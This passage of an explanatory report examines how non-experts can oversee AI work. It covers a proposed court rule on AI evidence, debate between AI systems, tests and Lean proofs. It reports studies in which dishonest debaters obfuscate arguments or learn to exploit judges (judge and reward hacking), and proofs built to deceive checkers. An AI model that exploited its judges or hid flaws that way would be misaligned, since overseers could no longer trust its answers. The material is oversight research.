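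The rule is not in force, and on 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it and revised the draft for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the proposal.

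The revised draft covers only AI. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to receive notice in advance. The accompanying note expects judges to consider:

- whether the training data represents the population involved in the case
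- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it
- whether the other side has received enough information about how and why it works

If nobody can explain how an AI system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude those results. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the system was trained and showing, for instance through validation studies, that it seldom makes mistakes. Many modern AI systems would need such evidence, so the judge would have to evaluate error rates, one of the two *Daubert* criteria that the judges in Gatowski's study understood least.

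Critics disagree about what is wrong with the rule. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association calls it redundant because the existing rules already handle sophisticated computer analysis. The 2021 murder trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin gives this view some support. Prosecutors wanted to show an enlarged drone video, and the defence objected that Apple's zoom function might add new pixels. The judge said he knew "less than anyone in the room about all of this stuff". Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) recounts that he withheld the video and told the prosecution to provide an expert, without needing a special rule.

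The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. One worry is that it would give lawyers a recognised way to present AI output without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

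Commenters also disagree about whether AI evidence is already being offered in court without an expert. A submission in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) reported finding no case where anyone had tried to present a generative AI system's conclusions without one. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already reaching courts without an expert, especially in criminal cases. They could both be right, because the first claim covers only generative AI, while the second may include other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition.

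Bellin would solve the problem by extending the hearsay rule and its many exceptions to AI output. The rule generally bars witnesses from testifying about what another person told them outside court. Furman's committee thought the rule was a poor fit for AI. The usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which nobody can do with an AI system.

### From the courtroom to AI oversight

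An overseer can cross-examine an AI system in a way that a court can't cross-examine a human witness, by asking it the same question 500 times with one fact changed each time. The hospital administrator could have someone run the dosing system on invented patients who differ only in kidney function, and a pharmacist could then check whether the doses change sensibly.

She could also use the questions in the draft rule's note. If the developer has never tested the system on patients like hers, or nobody independent has evaluated it, she can see the gap without knowing any pharmacology. A reassuring answer is harder to judge. The developer may give her a validation study with a confound, and the experiments on judges and jurors give little reason to think she would notice it.

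The difference between discernment and scepticism should matter for overseeing AI too. If a second system criticises the first, a non-expert may reject more bad protocols simply because she rejects more protocols overall. The juror experiments also suggest that the critic should show how a flaw changes the conclusion, as the visual demonstration did, instead of just naming the flaw.

The size of the courtroom effects is less likely to carry over to AI oversight. Most of these experiments used short written cases, and the flaws were in psychological research. An error in a drug dose or a contract may be easier or harder to see. Verdicts also depend on the burden of proof and on other evidence, so a change in guilty verdicts does not directly measure how well people judged the science.

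Unlike most AI oversight, a trial also includes an opponent with a strong reason to look for mistakes. If an expert's figures are wrong, the other side may pay another expert to find the error. Nobody in the hospital has that job unless the administrator assigns it. Jurors usually have to reach a verdict on the evidence the lawyers chose to present, whereas the administrator can keep the old protocol in force, ask for another test, and wait for the result.

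## Debates between AI systems before a non-expert judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, like opposing sides in a trial, and the overseer acts as the judge. Each system tries to expose the errors in the other's case. If that works, the overseer can choose between the answers without being able to do the task herself.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

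Debate was proposed mainly as a way to train AI systems. A system that faces a capable opponent should learn to give answers it can defend, and developers could then use its opening answer without running the debate. An overseer could also read a debate before making a particular decision.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that would apply to a founder who ships code he cannot read. One system writes a large change to a program, and a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer objects to a single step, which uses a library of ready-made code, because the library doesn't behave as the first system claims. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the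 reviewer replies that the company runs a different version, which the founder can check.

A debate about the dosing protocol could end on an equally simple point. One system might object that the protocol's cut-off for weak kidneys uses a measure that the hospital's laboratory doesn't report, which the administrator could settle by checking a laboratory report. But the systems might instead disagree about how quickly an 80-year-old's kidneys remove the drug, which she would be no better able to judge than the protocol itself.

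The judge should also let the debate continue until neither side can say anything more that would change her mind, even if she already feels sure. Irving and colleagues imagine two systems advising on a holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge could feel sure after each of these statements and change her mind after the next.

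### Why a lie should be harder to defend

The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw in it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

In theory, a judge could learn a lot from a debate between two AI systems. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The first system states the result at the halfway point as well as at the end. If the final result is wrong, there must be an error in one of the halves, and the opponent says which. They keep splitting the disputed part in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step. The judge checks only that step, but she learns something about the whole calculation, because if there were an error elsewhere, the opponent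 would have led her to it.

Computer scientists describe this using classes of problems. A judge limited to reasonably quick calculations can answer questions in a class called P by herself. If someone supplies the evidence, she can also check answers to questions in NP, which is thought to be larger. Irving and colleagues prove that a perfectly played debate would let her settle any question in PSPACE, which is thought to be larger still. PSPACE includes working out who wins a game such as Go, if the game has a limited number of moves. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes.

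Irving and colleagues were less sure about human judges. In one of their examples, a debate about a proof thousands of pages long comes down to whether one line follows from three others. All four lines are about functors, a concept from advanced mathematics. Someone who has never heard of functors might still see that the line follows, as long as the systems agree on the other three. But they ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion.

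"AI Safety via Debate" describes an experiment with a computer as the judge. It had to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, so the judge always had some evidence it could rely on.

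### Comparing debate with a single adviser

Researchers test whether the second system helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The researchers usually assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the system chooses which answer to argue for.

Ordinary consultancy is easier to beat than real AI advice, because a good model that chooses its own answer is usually right much more than half the time. Debate can therefore do better than consultancy and still do worse than the deference baseline. In *Confirmation bias*, described earlier, people who questioned or researched a model's preferred answer didn't beat that baseline.

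### Debates about a hidden text

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran early tests of debate with people, using one or two rounds of argument about reading questions from QuALITY. The debates didn't make the judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) points out that these judges could read the story for a short time. Later studies hid it from judges completely.

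*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether judges could choose the right answer to questions about a story they had not read. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which one person who had read the story argued for a single answer. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time.

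When GPT-4 did the arguing instead of people, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was bad at finding useful quotations. It was also bad at lying, and judges rejected 87% of its cases for wrong answers. Michael and colleagues conclude that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, though neither difference between GPT-4 and people was statistically significant.

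Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judges and had language models debate. The debates substantially helped human judges, who became more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

Hiding a text from judges is an imperfect way to simulate a lack of expertise. Irving and colleagues described the method as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Someone who hasn't read a science-fiction story can understand a line from it as soon as a debater quotes it. But an administrator judging a debate about a drug dose might see a genuine quotation from a pharmacology paper and still not know what it implies about the dose.

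Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in this research shrinks when the judge can also see the passage. This suggests some of the benefit comes from debaters finding the relevant lines, rather than from the judge getting better at checking claims. In a 2024 study where no text was hidden from the judge, AI judges who read a debate did not consistently outperform AI judges who answered the question without one.

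Judges also have few prior beliefs about the answer when the questions are about fiction. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. An overseer in a hospital or a company, by contrast, often has an opinion before reading anything.

Some of the errors in that study look avoidable. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In 38%, they missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. Stronger debaters might have found it, but the dishonest ones might also have found better lies.

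### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, accepted at NeurIPS 2026) tested people who lacked knowledge of a subject rather than access to a text. It covered ten scientific and technical subjects, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and images of black holes. Participants recruited online chose between two statements, then either read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

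The researchers analysed 507 human decisions in five experiments, but the main debate result comes from 92 people and the consultancy result from 80.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
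| Debate, vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 38 were right the first time and 53 the second. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. In consultancy, where people had a single persuasive adviser, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

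About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers identified these beliefs by asking people what they believed and, where necessary, dropped some responses at random to keep the groups with and without a false belief about equal. Judges who began with a false belief went from 20% to 44% correct, so they were still wrong more often than right. The others went from 62% to 70%.

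An accuracy of 57.6% is far from reliable, since 39 of the 92 judges still had the wrong answer after the debate. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error for a sample this small is about ten percentage points either way, so the final score alone doesn't show that these judges could do better than guessing. The better evidence for debate is that many more judges switched to the right answer than to the wrong one. Final accuracy was about nine percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy, but samples of this size could easily differ that much by chance.

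Participants would have done much better by asking an AI system and copying its answer. The researchers also used five commercial models as judges, which picked the right statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. When both answers have an equally able advocate, the judge can't see which one the AI would have chosen. Hiding that choice may be worthwhile if it is untrustworthy, for instance because training has rewarded the AI for pleasing people, but for these questions, hiding it removed the most useful piece of evidence.

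In one debate, the question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only supported research into them. One debater cited Concorde, the British-French airliner, and a ban in 1973. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had never heard of Concorde had to choose between two confident claims without a source to check. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the honest debater could have shown the judge a genuine quotation. That probably explains part of the difference between 84% and 57.6%, but the judges in that study were also more practised and learned the right answer after every debate.

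Judges' confidence after the debate partly indicated whether they were right. Among those who were at least 75% confident, 74% were correct. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75%, and only about 28% of decisions met it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had strong opinions. Carro and colleagues report that debate improved human accuracy more in their own study, though their judges started from a lower level. Experts had checked the labels on the COVID-19 claims against scientific papers, whereas Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements from reliable sources and did not have experts verify them.

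### Groups of judges

The voting results in the table come from 72 groups of three, which Carro and colleagues formed afterwards from people who had read the same debate and answered separately. A weighted vote, in which more confident judges count for more, gave the highest human accuracy in the study, 65.3%, though only two more groups were right than under a simple majority vote.

That average combines two kinds of group. The weighted vote was right 86% of the time in groups where most members had begun with a true general belief, and 44% of the time in groups where most had begun with a false one. Adding more people who share the false belief would probably make the second kind of group less accurate.

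In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63% to 62%, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Other participants discussed the question with two language models, one on each side, and their accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### AI systems as judges

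Developers would need AI judges for most of the debates used in training. Carro and colleagues found that debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Voting among AI judges produced no significant gain. When panels of copies of one model discussed their verdicts, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

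Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy by having AI judges assess a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. In the debates, a critic chose whether to agree with the solution. Debate raised the catch rate by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five model pairings, while the false alarm rate stayed roughly the same. It made no difference in the other two pairings.

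Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate didn't help. One of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the rest, it tended to summarise what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the courtroom experiments in which an opposing expert made jurors doubt both sides.

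Almost any competent critic will spot errors better than a non-expert, so the first condition is easy to meet. The second is much harder, because the administrator can check the critic's objection only if it leads to something she understands.

A judge who is right 58% of the time could still push a model in the right direction during training if her mistakes were random. But the people in Carro's study who began with false beliefs were wrong in a predictable direction, and a debater could learn to exploit that, which is a form of judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, the Gemini experiments on judge hacking described earlier also provided the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking. In another team's experiment, debate training made a model more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge.

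### Arguments too long to search

In theory, the opponent can always say which half of an argument contains the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that this often fails in practice. They ran debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges, and countered several tricks as they appeared. For instance, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. Their solution for AI debates was to save a copy of the debater at the time of the statement, so the opponent could ask the copy what it meant.

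Barnes and Christiano (2020) couldn't fix a problem they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater supports a false answer with a claim that sounds reasonable but may be false, then supports that claim with more like it until the argument is very long. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong.

A simple example concerns a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factor below a certain size and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. Splitting the range into smaller parts doesn't help, because the honest debater still can't say which part contains a factor.

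A judge might learn to distrust that particular argument. But in the physics debates, honest arguments could also be long, and a single error could ruin them. Whether the conclusion was true or false, the judge saw a complicated argument that one debater said was sound and the other said had a flaw somewhere. As with the conference schedule, checking a few steps at random would probably miss a single flaw.

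The judge would also need to gauge her confidence with implausible precision. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 steps that must all be right, and that errors in them are independent. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, she must be about 99.9% sure of each step. If she is only 99% sure of each, she should be about 37% sure of the conclusion. A non-expert can hardly tell 99% confidence from 99.9%, and Barnes and Christiano doubt that judges can reasonably be even 99% sure of such steps.

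Non-expert judges have particular trouble with debate because experts often know things for reasons they can't easily spell out. A pharmacist who has seen hundreds of similar patients may be justified in being 90% sure that a dose is too high. To convince an administrator by argument alone, the pharmacist might have to replace that experience with a long chain of claims about trials, kidney function and blood levels. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI systems. A system's own reasoning may be short even when the version a person could check is too long to write out.

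### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules to deal with this. One system, the prover, splits its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. They split that claim and continue until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong, and larger errors count for more.

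Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if the claim is false. On average it gains nothing, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from both sides. If all ten claims were true and the prover knew it, it would gain 0.1 every time.

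Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win under these rules, on two main assumptions. The prover must know the answer to every smaller claim, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the claims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

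A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the argument concludes that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, which gives a ρ of 4. An argument from ten claims that must all be true has a ρ of 10, because any one error overturns it.

The protocol will reject some correct arguments because they are unstable. A recommended dose that rests on many separate trials might pass, while one that rests on a long chain of calculations could fail even if the dose were right. The administrator would therefore see more false alarms rather than more missed errors, since the proof shows that an honest estimator can still beat an unstable false argument on average.

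The honest prover's guaranteed advantage also shrinks as the debate gets deeper. With d levels of splitting, it is 1/ρ^(d+1) of the full payoff, or only 1/256 when ρ is 4 and there are three levels. The estimator needs more computing power to keep its errors below such a small margin.

The guarantee assumes that the judge evaluates the final claim correctly. If that claim is about drug clearance and the judge knows nothing about the subject, the guarantee does not apply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not test the method on people. They have since corrected an error in how the main theorem in an earlier version of their paper defined stability.

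### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes stronger than its overseer, using four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a war game. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, oversight succeeded most often in debate for a given difference in ratings, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

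This does not necessarily conflict with Khan's finding that stronger debaters make judges more accurate. In the hidden-text experiments, a stronger debater could find better quotations, and the judge could understand them. Greater ability helps less if it produces arguments the judge cannot follow. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the difference in ability between judge and debaters is moderate. However, their human judges probably faced the largest difference in the study and still benefited, so the pattern is far from settled.

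The two debaters also need to be evenly matched. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may tell lies that the other cannot refute. They suggest using two copies of the same model, but copies are likely to make the same mistakes. Carro, Michael and their colleagues avoided this problem by assigning one debater to argue for the right answer. A hospital that doesn't know the right dose can't do that, and if both copies wrongly believe that the dose should be halved, the judge may never hear the alternative.

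## Tests, formal proofs and other checks a layperson can run

A debate helps the administrator only if one of the systems can identify an error and explain it in terms she understands. Some answers come with evidence she can check herself, so she doesn't need a debate to judge them.

Suppose an AI system tells a layperson that 8,051 is not a prime number because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Finding those factors takes some work, but she can confirm them on a calculator in seconds, whether or not the system is honest or good at arithmetic. If it tells her that 8,053 is prime, she would have to try dividing 8,053 by each of the 24 primes up to 89 to confirm it. Mathematicians know shorter proofs that a number is prime, but she would need some number theory to see why they work.

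One pair of factors shows that a number isn't prime, but showing that a number such as 8,053 is prime means ruling out every pair. Much of what overseers want to know is likewise that something never happens. A founder wants to know that no stranger can read his customers' records, and a hospital wants to know that no patient will get a dangerous dose. Someone who finds an exception can often demonstrate it to a layperson, but a thousand cases without one don't prove that there are none.

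### Comparing software with an original

Programmers write software as source code, and a compiler turns it into the machine code that a computer runs. Publishers usually sell only the machine code, so hobbyists who want to repair or adapt an old game try to work out source code that would produce it. This work, called decompilation, was historically "brutally difficult", according to a description quoted by Koebler (2026) in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, but AI now does it easily.

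Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes spending part of three months having AI agents rebuild a first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83% of its functions, the small units that make up a program, now match the original byte for byte.

To check a function, a hobbyist compiles the new source code and compares the result with the machine code in the game. If every byte matches, the hobbyist knows without reading the code that the computer will carry out the same instructions. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) attributes much of the agents' success to having an answer to compare their work with.

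The byte comparison doesn't show whether the other 17% of the functions behave like the originals, and a perfect match reproduces the original's bugs. A match also doesn't show that people can read the new source code, which they need to do to adapt the game. A major community tool for these projects shut down in October 2026, and GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* attributes the shutdown to a wave of low-effort AI work.

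The administrator could similarly have someone apply the dosing protocol to the records of 500 past patients and list every case where its dose differs from the one a pharmacist chose. She wouldn't know which dose was right, but she would have specific cases to ask a pharmacist about. This test would miss any mistake the pharmacists had also made, and any mistake about a kind of patient not among the 500.

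### Why working code can be unsafe

A founder with a new product has no original to compare it with, so he has to rely on tests. Each test gives the program an input and compares its output with an expected answer. He can run the tests without reading any code, and a failed test is good evidence that something is wrong with the program or the test.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because tests cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion inputs per second would need about 585 years to get through them all.

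Somebody also has to supply the expected answers. If the founder asks the AI to write both the program and its tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. Suppose he wants a discount to apply to orders of £50 or more, and the AI reads this as orders above £50. Its test for a £60 order will pass, and if it tests an order of exactly £50, it will probably set the expected answer to no discount. The founder could catch this by choosing a few inputs himself and working out the answers by hand. His own tests may still miss serious faults, as the student programmers' tests did in the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues.

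Security is harder to test because it concerns what people should not be able to do. The founder logs in, places an order, sees it on his account page and concludes that the page works. He may never try to open another customer's page by changing a number in the web address. He could do this with two test accounts and no programming knowledge, but he would have to know to try it.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 200 tasks from real software projects, all of which had led human programmers to write code with security holes. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions 61% of the time but secure ones only 10.5% of the time, so more than four in five of its working solutions were insecure. Someone who checked only that the features worked would have accepted all of those insecure solutions. The model is now old and the tasks were unusually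 hazardous, so current products may do much better.

Similar faults have appeared in publicly available applications. Lovable builds web applications from plain-language descriptions, so its customers don't need to know how to program. Semafor reported in 2025 that an employee of a competitor had scanned 1,645 applications made with Lovable and found that 170, about 10%, let anyone read information about their users. In early 2026, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left its database open, exposing about 1.5 million keys that agents used to log in. Moltbook's founder had said that he hadn't written any of the code himself. In both cases the applications worked normally, so ordinary users had no reason to notice the faults.

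### What a checked proof guarantees

A formal proof can cover every possible input. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, lets people write mathematical statements and proofs as code that a computer can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

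The author writes the statement of the theorem, then the proof. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that the proof follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (the basic assumptions). Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. A proof from a careless or dishonest AI system has to pass the same check as one from a famous mathematician. Lean checks every step, so it doesn't need an opponent to point out the faulty one, as the judge does in a debate about a long calculation.

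People can have good reason to accept a proof that they can't follow. OpenAI announced in 2026 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. But they have little doubt that the result is correct, and they say the Lean version played a key role in establishing this.

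Another OpenAI release shows what can happen without such a check. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects more errors remain.

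About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Lean would reject a proof with a wrong sign, unless the statement being proved contained the same mistake.

### Whether the theorem is the intended one

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person has to decide whether that statement means what the author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena blog gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

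People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it. An extreme example is a theorem about every whole number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so any statement about all of them is true.

The Lean code may also prove less than the paper claims. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw that the paper's code had passed Lean's check could easily believe that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

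According to the Xena post, a mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements easily, but some statements are enormous. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom has used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The Xena post says its writer has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional members of the list.

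The post argues that the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But a proof wouldn't rule out a definition loose enough to make the theorem easier to prove.

Experts found a weakness of this kind in OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI had proved that a version of the theory exists mathematically, and a committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the result. In early November 2026, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones.

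Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues concluded that since a computer can check whether the proof is valid, the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind its construction, which proof checkers don't test for.

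Lean greatly reduces how much work needs an expert. When Anthropic used its Claude model to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the code was 13 million lines long, but the theorem's statement takes only a few. A non-expert who wanted to rely on the theorem could have a computer check the proof and pay a mathematician to read the statement and the definitions behind it.

A carefully checked statement can change its meaning later. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes connecting two large bodies of Lean code to formalize a well-known conjecture about symmetry. When someone updates a definition, code that uses it may still pass the kernel's checks even though the theorems now mean something else. Guu calls the build-up of unchecked meanings "semantic debt", because people keep using the definitions as foundations for further work. Guu sees no remedy except the judgment of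 maintainers and expert communities, which mathematicians have always relied on.

### How far to trust the checker

There are several ways to check a Lean proof, and they require different levels of trust in its author. The official Lean reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

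| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue tick marks beside the theorem | Lean has accepted a proof of the statement | The authors of all the code the proof builds on, including that they left no gaps |
| List of the axioms used | Exposes unfinished proofs and extra assumptions in that code | The honesty of those authors |
| Second pass through the kernel | Exposes some bugs and simple tricks | That nobody has used more cunning tricks |
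| Comparison with a separately written statement, in an isolated environment | Protects against proofs designed to deceive | The isolation, the checking software and the separate statement |

The tick marks can mislead a newcomer because Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a proof. The marks still appear beside a theorem that relies on an earlier result with such a gap. A non-expert can detect the gap by listing the theorem's axioms with one command and comparing them with the three standard ones. None of the four checks shows that the theorem's statement means what the user wants it to mean.

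The kernel is also software and can have bugs. The July release notes for Lean (2026) describe a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even under the strictest of these checks. Running several independently written checkers makes this much less likely, because a false proof has to exploit a bug in each of them.

Checking can also take a powerful computer. The Xena post reports that its writer's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

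Lean can check proofs about software too. In *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used file compression program, into Lean. The new version passed its tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. A later search still found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one in a part of the program that had no specification and the other in the software that runs Lean programs.

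A proof could guarantee that a hospital's dosing software never goes above a stated maximum for any combination of age, weight and kidney function, but it couldn't show that the maximum was right, because that depends on what the drug does to patients.

### Translations the overseer cannot read

A doctor who sends a patient home with machine-translated instructions may be unable to read them. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) tested the system on 100 sets of emergency department instructions, containing 647 sentences. Google Translate got 92% of the sentences right in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. Each set averaged six or seven sentences, so if the errors fell at random, about four in ten sets of Chinese instructions would contain at least one potentially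 harmful sentence. Translation systems have improved a great deal since then, but a doctor who doesn't know the patient's language still can't read the instructions.

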